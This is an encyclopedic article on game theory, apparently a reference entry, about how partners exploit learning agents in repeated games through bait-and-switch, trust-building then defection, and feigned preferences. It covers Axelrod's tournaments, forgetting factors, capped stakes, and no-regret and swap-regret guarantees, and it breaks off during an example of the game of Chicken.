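# Fast adaptation to a partner's changes as an opening for manipulation

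## Changing partners and the cost of updating too fast or too slowly

When two parties deal with each other repeatedly, each can use the other's past conduct to predict what it will do next. A bank raises the credit limit of a customer who repays, and a program that plays many hands against one opponent shifts towards the moves that have been working. This helps an agent adapt when its partner changes, but a partner who knows it is being watched can stage a change. An agent that updates quickly on signs of goodwill is easy for such a partner to manipulate, while one that updates slowly turns away partners who have really reformed and keeps trusting a partner with a long good record for some time after that partner has started to cheat.

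Research on this dilemma comes from game theory, economics, computer science and psychology, which use different terms. Here, the *learner* is the agent that changes its behaviour in response to its partner's past actions. A *manipulator* is a partner that chooses its actions to steer the learner's future behaviour for its own profit. It does this with a *bait-and-switch*, acting one way until the learner responds favourably, then another way to profit from the response. Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, give the example of a pool shark, who plays badly until a stranger agrees to play for money and then plays well.

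### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Much of the theory starts from one small game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* traces it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who discussed such puzzles at the Rand Corporation in 1950, and credits Albert Tucker with the story of two prisoners behind the name. Two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. The political scientist Robert Axelrod used the game for two computer tournaments around 1980. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, who got the surviving code of the later one running again, give his payoffs as 5, 3, 1 and 0. The learner's payoff comes first in each cell:

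| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Learner cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Learner defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A *best response* is the action or strategy that earns the most against a given strategy of the other player. If the partner cooperates, the learner earns 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the partner defects, the learner earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is the best response either way, so two players who both choose their best response earn 1 each, although they would earn 3 each if both cooperated.

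In a *repeated game*, the same players play such a game many times and remember the earlier rounds. Each can punish defection or reward cooperation in later rounds, which changes the best response. Tit for tat, the strategy that won both of Axelrod's tournaments, cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. A player who always defects against it earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round. A player who always cooperates with it earns 3 in every round, so their total is the same as the defector's after two rounds and higher from the third round on.

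That calculation holds only if the players expect further rounds. In a round that both know is the last, neither can punish or reward the other afterwards, so defection is again the best response. Players who foresee this have a reason to defect in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. For this reason, Axelrod did not tell the entrants in his second tournament how long the games would be. In ordinary dealings, often only one player knows which round is the last, as when a partner plans to leave without telling the learner.

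### Reading a partner who may change

To find a best response, a learner needs some idea of the strategy it faces. *Opponent modelling* means estimating another agent's strategy from its past actions and choosing one's own play accordingly. Otto Borufsen, one of Axelrod's entrants, wrote a program that did this, documented in *Source code for axelrod.strategies.axelrod_second* from Axelrod-Python, an open-source library of strategies for the game. The program mostly copied its partner's last move. Every 25 rounds it also counted how often the partner had cooperated, and if the partner seemed to be playing randomly or almost never cooperating, the program defected until the next count.

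Any such model relies on old data. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) points out that an opponent may be improving its play or adapting to the learner, so a model that assumes a fixed opponent can predict a strategy no longer in use. In *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018), a trained agent had to work out how cooperative its partner was while the partner switched between a cooperative and a selfish policy, in one of the games every 50 to 200 episodes. The agent needed several episodes to notice a switch, and its accuracy fell when switches came quickly because the partner might switch again before the agent had adjusted.

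A learner also cannot always find the best response by experimenting. Suppose the partner has cooperated so far. It may always cooperate, in which case the best response is to defect every round. Or it may be playing grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until the first defection and then defects for good, in which case the learner should keep cooperating. The learner can only tell the two apart by defecting once, and if the partner is playing grim trigger, it will never cooperate again. *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games* (DiGiovanni and Tewari, 2021) cites this pair of opponents as a case in which no algorithm can guarantee the best response to both.

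A learner can choose how long to hold on to old evidence. The *forgetting factor* sets the rate at which older observations lose weight in an estimate of a partner. The example here and the longer one further on are this reference's own arithmetic, not published results. Suppose the learner keeps a weighted average of the partner's record, counting a cooperative round as 1 and a defection as 0, and cooperates as long as the average is above one half. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, the learner multiplies the weight of every old observation by 0.9 each round. A partner with a very long record of defection must then cooperate for seven rounds before the learner cooperates back, and a partner with a very long record of cooperation can defect seven times before the learner stops cooperating. If the factor is 0.4, a single round is enough in either direction. If the learner forgets nothing, a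 partner that cooperates for the first hundred rounds can then defect a hundred times before the learner stops.

Forgetting therefore limits how much a partner can exploit a good record it has built up, and the rate of forgetting also determines how easily a bad partner can escape its past. Ahmadi and colleagues study a blunter form of forgetting, in which the learner only counts how often its partner played each action in the last *m* rounds.

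*Body-Reservoir Governance in Repeated Games* (2026) simulates both a slow-adapting and a fast-adapting agent. The slow agent's behaviour came from a feedback network that changed gradually. When its partner defected for 100 rounds in a row, the agent's output fell only from about 0.98 to about 0.96, and it recovered within a few rounds of the partner's return to cooperation. The fast agent added a monitor that switched it to a retaliating strategy when things went badly, and it reacted quickly both to defection and to renewed cooperation.

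*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports a language-model agent that behaved much like tit for tat in a game where higher numbers are more aggressive moves. When the experimenters forced the opponent's move up to 5.625 for one round, the agent answered with 5.0. When they forced it down to 2.5 in the next round, the agent immediately returned to its cooperative level of 3.75. Because the opponent's moves were scripted, the results measure how fast the agent reacted but give little evidence of how much a manipulator who knew that speed could gain at its expense.

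### Brief repentance and the spent record

A partner who knows that the learner updates fast can cooperate briefly and then defect again. How much the partner gains from this depends on what it loses when it returns to cooperation, and in the plain prisoner's dilemma it loses a lot. Suppose the learner plays tit for tat and the partner alternates between defection and cooperation. After the opening round, the partner scores 5 whenever it defects and 0 whenever it cooperates, because the learner is then punishing the previous defection. The partner averages 2.5, less than the 3 it would get from steady cooperation, and the learner also averages 2.5. The standard definition of the game guarantees that alternating scores less than steady cooperation, since it requires two rounds of mutual cooperation to be worth more than one successful defection plus one turn as the victim (6 against 5 here).

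Two changes make the attack profitable. The first is that the learner forgives before it has punished. If the learner cooperates throughout, the alternating partner gets 5 and 3 by turns, an average of 4, while the learner averages 1.5. The second is that the stakes vary, and the partner returns to cooperation when little is at risk and defects when a lot is.

Against a slow updater, the manipulator uses *trust-building then defection*, building a record of real cooperation before betraying the learner. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, a partner with a long good record can defect seven times in a row and collect 35 points, where cooperation would have earned it 21. The learner gets nothing in those rounds, and if the partner then leaves, it escapes punishment. Slow updating also hurts partners with no bad intentions. A former defector who has really changed must cooperate for seven rounds,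 earning 0 each time, while the learner goes on defecting. That gives the former defector good reason to give up and look for someone else.

Both attacks had early versions in Axelrod's second tournament. David Gladstein's entry, Tester, defected on the first move to test the other program's response. If the other program ever retaliated, Tester cooperated and then played tit for tat for the rest of the game. Otherwise, it kept defecting about half the time. Craig Feathers's entry, Tranquilizer, cooperated for the first dozen or two moves with a cooperative partner and then defected once. If the partner did not retaliate, Tranquilizer defected more often, but as long as its own score stayed high, it never defected twice in a row or in more than a quarter of the rounds. When it defects in a quarter of the rounds, a partner that keeps cooperating averages 2.25 points a round and Tranquilizer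 averages 3.5.

Axelrod-Python lists Tester as finishing 46th and Tranquilizer 27th out of 63. Such attacks can work, but this tournament had few exploitable opponents. Knight and colleagues note that many entrants had read about tit for tat's earlier victory and built programs that resembled it or did well alongside it, so the field was full of quick retaliators. When they replayed the tournament 25,000 times, tit for tat won about 63% of the runs and Borufsen's program won most of the rest. When they enlarged the field to 272 strategies, most of the top places went to programs trained automatically, which appeared to owe part of their success to exploiting weaker opponents. Borufsen's program came 16th, the best placing of any original entry.

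Fast updating does harm even when nobody is manipulating anyone, because a fast updater mistakes accidents for real changes in the partner. After one accidental defection, two players using tit for tat will take turns punishing each other until another accident stops them. Knight and colleagues flipped 1% of moves at random in the original field of 63 programs, and average cooperation fell from 75% to 65%. Borufsen's program, which had a rule for breaking out of alternating defections, finished 10th, ahead of tit for tat. Knight and colleagues reasonably add that many of the original entrants would probably have built in some protection against errors had they known to expect them.

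### How fast a stake can grow

The prisoner's dilemma fixes the payoffs, so the learner can't choose how much to risk, as most real learners can. Suppose instead that the learner stakes an amount *s* in each round. If the partner honours the stake, both gain *s*. If the partner betrays, the learner loses *s* and the partner gains 2*s*. The stake starts at 1, and the learner multiplies it by *q* after every honoured round.

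| Growth rate *q* | Learner's earnings from six honoured rounds | Learner's total after three honoured rounds and a betrayal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | +2 |
| 1.5 | 20.8 | +1.4 |
| 2 | 63 | −1 |
| 3 | 364 | −14 |

Faster growth in the stake is far better with an honest partner, but with a manipulator, doubling (*q* = 2) is the fastest constant growth rate at which the learner's loss never exceeds the first stake. If the first stake is 1 and the stake doubles each round, the learner has earned 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 after three honoured rounds and has 8 at risk in the fourth. After *n* honoured rounds it has earned 2ⁿ − 1 and has 2ⁿ at risk, so a betrayal leaves it at −1 whenever it comes. At any faster rate, the learner has earned 1 after a single honoured round and has *q* at risk, so a betrayal then leaves it at 1 − *q*, which is worse than −1. At any slower rate above 1, the earnings cover more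 of the next stake, and the learner loses a full 1 only if the betrayal comes in the first round.

The guarantee protects the learner's starting position but does little to discourage the manipulator. A partner who honours three rounds and then betrays gains 7 + 16 = 23. It can gain more by waiting, because betraying at a stake of 8 earns 16, while honouring that round and betraying at 16 earns 8 + 32 = 40. As long as the stake keeps doubling, the manipulator does best to look trustworthy until the last round it expects to play, so under this rule a record of honouring every round is weak evidence of what the partner will do next.

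*Bounded credit* is a cap on how much a learner risks with a partner, often tied to what the partner has already contributed. Doubling is one such cap, since each round's stake equals the learner's earnings from this partner plus the initial 1. A stricter rule, which some game-playing programs use, lets the learner risk only its past winnings. The cap can also be a fixed ceiling. If the learner doubles its stake to 8 and then holds it there, a betrayal in the first round at 8 leaves it with a net loss of 1. A betrayal one round later leaves it with a net gain of 7, and each further honoured round before the betrayal adds 8 to that gain.

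People seem to extend credit in roughly this way without instruction. In *The development of cooperative relationships*, subjects chose how much money to give a partner, and the experimenters doubled the gifts. Donations rose over successive rounds, and subjects tended to match changes in what their partner gave. *One Step at a Time* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) compared groups that began at a high stake, groups that jumped to it after a few easy periods, and groups whose stakes rose gradually. The gradual groups coordinated best once the stakes were high. The outcome of the game depended on the lowest contribution in the group, so the result is about building confidence among people who all gain from coordinating. The experiment did not test protection against a partner who gains by cheating.

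A more cautious learner also earns less from an honest partner. In the table, a learner that doubles instead of tripling earns 301 fewer points over six rounds. In *Building trust*, Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021) find a related drawback in a model where a sender decides how much to entrust to a receiver who may keep it. Starting low and raising the stake limits what the sender loses by a betrayal, and when trustworthy receivers are scarce, it makes trust possible where an all-or-nothing choice would have prevented it. But when trustworthy receivers are common enough, senders facing the all-or-nothing choice would have trusted fully from the start, and building up slowly can reduce the two sides' combined payoff. They point to microcredit, where lenders begin with loans usually described as too small to help the borrower.

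### After a betrayal

A cap that works once can still fail against a partner who comes back. Suppose the learner doubles its stake as before and starts again at 1 after each betrayal. It loses 1 in every cycle, however long the cycle lasts. A manipulator who honours three rounds, betrays in the fourth and repeats this ten times gains 230 and leaves the learner at −10, and nothing in the rule prevents this from continuing. Brief repentance is profitable here because the partner gains at stakes of 1, 2 and 4 while repenting, then betrays at 8.

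A learner can limit its losses by halving its starting stake after every betrayal. It loses 1 in the first cycle, 1/2 in the second, 1/4 in the third, and so on, so its total loss stays below 2 no matter how often the partner betrays it. This is *cautious re-trust*, which means requiring more evidence before trusting a partner that has betrayed before, or starting again with smaller stakes. But a partner who reforms then takes longer to regain trust. After three betrayals the starting stake is 1/8, and the partner needs three extra honoured rounds to get back to a stake of 1. Over the first six honoured rounds after the reform, the learner earns about 7.9, compared with 63 if it had restarted at 1.

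*Starting Small and Commitment* models two partners who are unsure of each other and together set the stakes of their relationship. When the stakes start small, cooperation between trustworthy partners remains viable however pessimistic they are at first. That is encouraging for a learner with good reason to be suspicious, but the model deals with uncertainty about what kind of partner one has, not with a known betrayer who changes.

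The learner can choose how much to cut its starting stake after each betrayal. If it multiplies the stake by *r* each time, its total loss stays below 1/(1 − *r*). With *r* = 3/4, this limit is 4, compared with 2 for *r* = 1/2. But after three betrayals the starting stake is still about 0.42, and a reformed partner brings it back to at least 1 in two honoured rounds instead of three. As *r* approaches 1, the wait disappears, but the limit on losses grows without bound. The limit also applies only to a partner the learner can recognise, because one who returns under a new name starts again at a stake of 1.

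## Proofs of what a manipulator can gain from a learner

Tester and Tranquilizer profited from some programs in Axelrod's tournament but not others. A proof can establish the most that any manipulator could gain from a given kind of learner. Measuring this gain requires a standard of honest play, and most of this literature uses the *Stackelberg value*, the most a player can earn by announcing a fixed, possibly random, strategy and letting the other respond to it. A player who announces that they will toss a coin every round hides their next move but doesn't mislead anyone about their strategy. Ahmadi and colleagues therefore count random play as honest, and they call whatever a manipulator earns above the Stackelberg value its *deception bonus*.

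### Learners that count past actions

Ahmadi and colleagues also study learners that count their partner's actions over the whole game rather than over the last *m* rounds, and they call both kinds *count-based*. Their main example is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), a rule that plays whichever action would have earned the most against all the partner's actions counted so far. ERM is the right rule if the partner draws every action from the same fixed distribution, and a manipulator profits by making that assumption false.

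One of their games works like a guessing game. The manipulator plays heads or tails, and the learner guesses which, or passes. The learner's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Learner guesses heads | Learner guesses tails | Learner passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulator plays heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | tiny, 0 |
| Manipulator plays tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | tiny, 0 |

The payoff for passing is so small that it adds up to less than one point over the whole game. A manipulator who announces a fair coin toss earns nothing, because the learner passes. If it announces a coin that clearly favours one side, the learner guesses that side and the manipulator loses on average. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0. Against an ERM learner, though, the manipulator can simply alternate:

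| Round | Heads and tails so far | Learner | Manipulator | Manipulator earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 0 | guesses heads (breaking a tie) | tails | +1 |
| 2 | 0 and 1 | guesses tails | heads | +1 |
| 3 | 1 and 1 | passes | tails | 0 |
| 4 | 1 and 2 | guesses tails | heads | +1 |
| 5 | 2 and 2 | passes | tails | 0 |
| 6 | 2 and 3 | guesses tails | heads | +1 |

The last two lines repeat until the game ends. After 1,000 rounds the manipulator has 501 points, about half a point a round, and the learner has lost about as much. The learner would have lost nothing by passing every time.

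The learner in this example remembers every round and can still be exploited, but a shorter memory can make things worse. Suppose the learner counts only the last *m* rounds, where *m* is odd. Once its memory is full, heads and tails can't tie, so the learner always guesses whichever is in the majority. The manipulator plays the other side and earns a full point every round, whether *m* is 1 or 101. Against the learner that remembers everything, the manipulator uses up the imbalance in the record by exploiting it, and then needs a round to create a new one. When old rounds drop out of the count, the imbalance can return without that extra round. With an even *m*, there can be ties, and for *m* = 2 the manipulator's best average is again half a point.

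The learner can be exploited because anyone who knows the record of play knows its next move. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Repeated Games* (Collina and Schneider) gives a rock-paper-scissors example in which the manipulator beats the same kind of learner in every round, even though the learner has unlimited memory.

The size of the bonus depends heavily on the game. In one of Ahmadi and colleagues' games, the learner has one action that always gives it 1 and another that always gives it 0. The manipulator could get 10 if the learner chose the second action, but no record of play can make that action attractive to the learner, so the bonus is zero.

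At the other extreme, they add an action to the guessing game that gives the manipulator a large number of points, *B*, and harms the learner, if the learner is passing. The manipulator plays tails, then heads, which makes the learner pass in the third round, and then uses the new action to collect *B*. The learner then goes back to guessing, and the manipulator wins every remaining round. With *B* = 1,000 and 100 rounds, the manipulator earns 1,099 points. Honest play earns it less than one point in total, because the learner stops passing unless the announced chance of the new action is tiny. The bonus has no upper limit, since *B* can be any size.

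Baiting can also take a very long time. Ahmadi and colleagues construct a game in which the manipulator earns nothing until it has brought several of the learner's running totals back to zero at once. With four bait actions, this first happens in round 12,901. A learner in such a game could not treat thousands of harmless rounds as evidence that its partner had no plan.

### How hard the best deception is to find

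Ahmadi and colleagues prove that finding the manipulator's best sequence against an ERM learner is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a practical amount of time. The problem remains NP-hard if the manipulator accepts any fixed fraction of the best payoff, and even if the game is zero-sum, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. *Planning Against Learning in Rank-1 Games* (2026) reports that planning against a learner is also hard in rank-one games, a class close to zero-sum games in which an ordinary equilibrium is easy to compute.

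The difficulty of finding the best sequence gives a learner little protection, because it comes from games with many actions. For a manipulator with few actions, Ahmadi and colleagues give an exact method that fills in a table of the best payoff for every possible set of counts. With two actions and 1,000 rounds, the table has at most about a million entries, which a computer can fill in easily. A manipulator can also gain without the best sequence, for example by alternating heads and tails.

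They also show that a limited memory makes planning easier. If the manipulator's payoffs are never negative and the game is divided into blocks of *m* rounds, at least half of the best possible total must come from either the odd-numbered or the even-numbered blocks. The manipulator can therefore spend one block filling the learner's memory with the most useful bait, profit in the next, and repeat. This plan earns at least half of what a perfect plan would, and the time needed to compute it grows only polynomially with *m* if the number of actions is fixed.

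When the learner's memory is very short, the manipulator can do even better. With two actions and a memory of ten rounds, the learner's memory has only 1,024 possible states. The manipulator can find the cycle of states with the highest average payoff and repeat it until the game ends. Its total shortfall compared with a perfect plan does not grow with the length of the game. This formalizes the brief repentance in the previous section, where a partner cooperates just long enough to push its defections out of the record.

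Ahmadi and colleagues estimated the typical size of the bonus by drawing payoffs at random between −1 and 1 and averaging over 500 games for each setting. Against an ERM learner, the average bonus was low in general games and much larger in zero-sum games, where it also rose with the number of actions. In both kinds of game, it grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. They suggest that deception is worthwhile in competitive settings and adds little where both sides can gain from working together. That may be right on average, but payoffs drawn independently at random rarely resemble a trust relationship, in which one side's cooperation gives the other a chance to gain by betraying it.

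### Why a long memory can help the manipulator

ERM is an easy target because it never randomises. Practical learning algorithms usually do, and many of them are *no-regret*, meaning that their average payoff ends up at least as good as that of the best single action in hindsight. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) show in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that, under a mild condition on the game, a manipulator facing such a learner can always get very close to its Stackelberg value by playing its best honest strategy and waiting for the learner to respond.

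In a zero-sum game, a manipulator facing a no-regret learner can't average more than the value of the game in the long run. The learner does about as well as the best fixed action against the manipulator's overall mixture of moves, and whatever the learner gains, the manipulator loses. In the guessing game, a no-regret learner would lose almost nothing per round, because passing every time is one of the fixed actions it has to match. The large bonuses in random zero-sum games therefore come from the weakness of ERM and would largely disappear against a no-regret learner, given enough rounds.

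Deng and colleagues found that outside zero-sum games, having no regret does not by itself protect a learner from manipulation. They studied *mean-based* learners, which almost never play an action whose total past payoff is clearly lower than another's. Specifically, if an action's total is behind by more than a fraction γ of the number of rounds, the learner plays it with probability at most γ, and γ shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer. Several standard algorithms are mean-based, including Multiplicative Weights, which keeps a running score for each action and plays high-scoring ones more often.

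Their example has three actions for the learner, whose payoff again comes first. The 0.1 stands in for a payoff that they let shrink as the game gets longer:

| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Mid | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulator plays Top | 0.1, 0 | −1, −2 | 0, −2 |
| Manipulator plays Bottom | −1, 0 | 1, −2 | 0, 2 |

The manipulator wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if it announces that it will play Bottom more than half the time, the learner chooses Mid and the manipulator loses 2. If it announces Bottom half the time or less, it can't average more than 0, so its Stackelberg value is 0.

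Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds, and the manipulator plays Top for the first 500 and Bottom for the rest. By round 500, Left has a total of +50, Right has 0 and Mid has −500. After the switch, Left loses a point a round and drops level with Right at about round 550. Mid gains a point a round but starts from −500, so it only catches up at the end. For the 450 rounds in between, the learner plays Right and the manipulator earns 2 points a round. The manipulator finishes with about 900 points, whereas honest play would have earned it nothing.

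The learner sees all of the manipulator's moves and updates its totals correctly, but 500 old rounds of Top outweigh the new evidence. Measured by regret, the usual standard, the learner hasn't done badly, because its total is about 0 and no single action played throughout would have earned more. A manipulator can therefore gain a lot from a learner that has no regret.

*Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026) describes a similar bait-and-switch against learners that use UCB, a family of algorithms that favour actions whose payoff might be high. The manipulator first makes a target action pay well. Once the learner's estimate of that payoff has risen, the manipulator switches to moves that profit from the learner's choice and make that choice a poor one. The strategy beats honest play in games that meet three stated conditions, but the paper does not claim that it works in every game.

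### Swap regret and separate records

Regret compares the learner with someone who played one action throughout. *Swap regret* makes a finer comparison, asking how much the learner could have gained by replacing each of its actions, wherever it occurred, with another. If *a*ₜ is the manipulator's action in round *t*, *b*ₜ the learner's, and *u* the learner's payoff, then

swap regret = the maximum over all rules π of Σₜ [*u*(*a*ₜ, π(*b*ₜ)) − *u*(*a*ₜ, *b*ₜ)],

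where π names a replacement for each action and may leave some of them unchanged. In the 1,000-round example, the rule "play Mid whenever you played Right" turns about 450 rounds worth 0 into 450 rounds worth 1. The learner's ordinary regret is about zero and its swap regret is about 450.

For a *no-swap-regret* learner, this total divided by the number of rounds approaches zero as the game goes on. Deng and colleagues prove that such a learner holds the manipulator to its Stackelberg value in the long run. Collina and Schneider explain why without algebra. They group the rounds by what the learner played. In the rounds where the learner played Right, the manipulator used some mixture of Top and Bottom. If the learner has no swap regret, Right was close to a best response to that mixture, so the manipulator earned about as much as if it had announced the mixture and let the learner respond.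 The same holds for Left and Mid. The manipulator can't have averaged much above its Stackelberg value in any of these groups, so it can't have done so overall.

A standard way to build such a learner is to have it keep a separate record for each of its own actions. In the example, the 500 rounds of Top would mostly go into the record for Left. Once the learner moved to Right, the record for Right would contain almost only rounds of Bottom, so Mid would soon look better and the learner would switch. The total amount of memory is the same as before, but different old rounds count when the learner decides whether to stay with its current action.

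If a learner has only two actions and no regret, it also has no swap regret, because replacing one action with the other whenever it was played is the same as playing the other throughout. Deng and colleagues' counterexample therefore needed three actions.

This kind of protection doesn't have to make the learner worse off elsewhere. Collina and Schneider call an algorithm Pareto-optimal if no other algorithm does at least as well for the learner against every possible manipulator and better against some of them. They report that every no-swap-regret algorithm is Pareto-optimal, but that a large family of mean-based algorithms, including Multiplicative Weights, is not.

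Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022), in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*, prove the converse. If an algorithm has swap regret *R* against some sequence of payoffs, there is a game in which a manipulator earns *R*/2 more than its Stackelberg value. They construct this game by giving the learner the payoffs from that sequence and setting the manipulator's payoff to half of what the learner loses by not making the swap. A learner that always responded best would lose nothing, so the manipulator's Stackelberg value is at most zero, while replaying the sequence earns it *R*/2. The result guarantees that each such algorithm can be exploited in some game, but not necessarily in a given one.

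These guarantees can seriously hinder cooperation, because regret is calculated with the partner's moves held fixed and leaves out how the partner would have reacted to different play. In the prisoner's dilemma, defection is the best response to either move, so a no-regret learner must end up defecting almost all the time. A partner can't bait it into trusting, but it misses the gains from mutual cooperation with a partner that retaliates against defection. Algorithms that punish exploitation but still allow cooperation have to meet a different standard.

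Low swap regret over a whole game also doesn't guarantee that a learner responds quickly each time its partner changes. In games where players have limited budgets, ordinary no-regret learning can't be achieved, and *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) sets a goal better suited to a learner whose partner changes. The learner should do well in every stretch during which the partner keeps to one mixture of moves, and a manipulator should still gain nothing from steering the learner.

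### Private information and several learners

In many interactions the learner knows something that the manipulator doesn't. A bidder in an auction, for example, knows what the item is worth to it, and this may change from round to round. Mansour and colleagues found games in which a manipulator earns more than its Stackelberg value even when such a learner runs a separate no-swap-regret algorithm for each value the item might have. The extra gain grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

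Their proposed protection applies swaps to complete plans, each specifying an action for every value the learner might have. They call the resulting measure *polytope swap regret* and prove that if the learner keeps it low, the manipulator can gain no more than its Stackelberg value. However, the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of possible values, and their algorithm's running time grows with the number of plans. A bidder with ten possible bids and six possible values already has a million plans. They suspect that no algorithm can avoid this growth.

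In *Strategizing against No-Regret Learners in First-Price Auctions*, Rubinstein and Zhao (2024) settled a question that Mansour and colleagues had left open, proving that low polytope swap regret is also necessary as long as none of the possible values is vanishingly rare. They also studied first-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. They showed that a rival can't beat its Stackelberg value in the long run against a mean-based bidder whose value for the item is fixed and publicly known. When the bidder's value is private and varies, the rival can do much better in some auctions.

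A manipulator may also face several learners at once, as the owner of an online marketplace faces its sellers. In *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) call a group of learners non-manipulable if a manipulator, whatever its payoffs, gains nothing in the long run by varying its strategy over time. A single no-regret learner is non-manipulable exactly when it has no swap regret, but a group can be manipulable even if every learner in it has no swap regret.

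In the counterexample, two learners each earn a point for matching the manipulator's choice of 0 or 1, and the manipulator earns a point whenever the learners differ. Both learners run the same no-swap-regret algorithm, so in every round they choose 1 with the same probability *p*, but they draw their actions independently. They therefore differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at 1/2 when *p* = 1/2. The manipulator keeps *p* close to 1/2 by alternating 0 and 1. A fixed random strategy can't do this, because even a fair coin produces uneven runs that pull the learners away from 1/2. The proof guarantees the manipulator an advantage of only about 0.00001 points a round, though the actual advantage may be larger. This is weak evidence of practical danger, but it shows that protecting each learner individually doesn't necessarily protect them jointly.

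The same proof shows roughly how many rounds these guarantees need before they become meaningful. Its version of the algorithm has an expected swap regret of at most 4√*T* over *T* rounds. In a game where a learner can earn at most one point a round, that allows a regret of 40 points over 100 rounds and 400 points over 10,000. The bound therefore gives the learner little protection against a partner who plans to leave after 50 rounds.

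Collina and colleagues construct algorithms that protect a group. In every round, each learner computes a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player would gain by deviating alone, for an artificial game based on the history so far. The learners need to know each other's payoffs but not the manipulator's. Computing an equilibrium every round is slow, and Collina and colleagues prove that a fast algorithm for protecting groups in every game would also give a fast algorithm for finding equilibria, which most computer scientists think doesn't exist. Their proof uses a manipulator whose payoff equals the amount one of the learners could gain by deviating, so learners that keep this manipulator's payoff at zero have in effect found an equilibrium. If the learners could share secret random numbers, the problem would reduce to the case of a single learner, but competing sellers may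 not trust each other enough to do this, and rules on sharing information may forbid it.

### Deceiving a learner that sets the terms

So far the learner has responded to the manipulator. Sometimes the learner is the *leader*, who commits to a strategy first. To choose well, it must learn what the *follower* wants. Suppose a buyer values an item at 10 and makes a seller a take-it-or-leave-it offer in each round. The seller's cost is 2. If the seller accepts any offer that covers its cost, the buyer will soon offer 2. If the seller refuses everything below 8, the buyer concludes that the cost is 8 and offers that. The seller then gains 6 a round instead of nothing, and the buyer's gain falls from 8 to 2.

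*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) studies followers that deceive the leader by behaving as if they had different payoffs. Earlier methods for learning a follower's payoffs assumed honest responses, and the paper shows that this assumption can lead the leader to a very poor strategy. The leader can reduce the loss by choosing its policy with deception in mind. Finding the best such policy is computationally intractable, although the best strategy against an honest follower can be computed efficiently. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) treats the follower's choice of which false payoffs to act out as an optimisation problem.

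This is harder to catch than bait-and-switch because the seller never has to betray the buyer. It can act as if its cost were 8 for as long as the relationship lasts. Updating faster or slower won't help the buyer, because all the buyer's evidence supports the same false conclusion.

Limiting how far the follower can depart from honest behaviour helps the leader. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (Güçlü, Bose and Başar, 2026) studies a leader who estimates a follower's type from noisy observations. A manipulation budget caps the total of the follower's squared deviations from the response that would suit it best in each round. Over *T* rounds, the leader's unavoidable loss from not knowing the type grows like the larger of log *T* and the budget, up to a maximum proportional to *T*. For 10,000 rounds, log *T* is about 9. Leaving constant factors aside, a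 budget below 9 adds little to the loss that noise already causes, while a budget of 1,000 makes the loss about a hundred times larger. Under a fixed learning rule, however, a bigger budget can sometimes reduce the leader's loss.

### What the manipulator has to know

Most of these results assume that the manipulator knows a great deal. In Collina and Schneider's model, it knows both players' payoffs and the learner's algorithm, and it plans the entire game in advance. The learner knows only its own payoffs and, after each round, sees what the manipulator did. Assuming a fully informed manipulator is appropriate for proving that a learner is safe, since the learner will also be safe against a less informed one. But the same assumption makes the proofs of danger less worrying, because a real manipulator may know too little to carry out the attack.

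For a manipulator, knowing when the game will end can matter as much as knowing the learner's algorithm. In Deng and colleagues' example, the manipulator earns nothing until about round 550, so its earlier play is wasted if the learner leaves before then. If the game continues past round 1,000 and the manipulator keeps playing Bottom, Mid takes the lead and the manipulator starts losing 2 points a round. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (2026) cites a related result on contracts, in which uncertainty about how long the relationship will last can reduce what a party gains by exploiting a learning agent instead of offering it a fixed contract.

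Keeping the learning rule secret offers less protection, at least for learners with short memories. Ahmadi and colleagues consider a manipulator that knows only that the learner's rule belongs to a known family of count-based rules, each with a memory of *m* rounds. The manipulator works out a good sequence of bait and profit against each rule, then tries all the sequences and gradually concentrates on whichever earns the most. In the long run it earns at least half of what it could have earned by knowing the rule from the start. Searching for the best sequence reduces its earnings by on the order of √(*k* *m* *T*) points over *T* rounds, where *k* is the number of possible rules and no round is worth more than one point. With ten rules and a memory of five rounds, that is about 71 points over 100 rounds, which could be most of the profit, but only about 707 over 10,000.

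The proof assumes that the manipulator has a neutral action that gives both players a payoff of zero. Playing it *m* times clears the learner's memory, so a failed experiment has no effect on later play. The theorem does not cover learners that remember everything or that defect permanently after one betrayal, because the manipulator cannot reset them this way.

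## Proofs about adapting without rewarding exploitation

A learner with low swap regret holds a manipulator to its Stackelberg value. In some games that is little protection, because a partner can reach its Stackelberg value simply by making an unfair demand and sticking to it. DiGiovanni and Tewari give an example in *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games*, using the game of Chicken, where each player either yields or insists. The learner's payoff comes first in each cell:

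| | Partner yields | Partner insists |
|---|---|---|
| Learner yields | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25, 1 |
| Learner insists | 1, 0.25 | 0, 0 |

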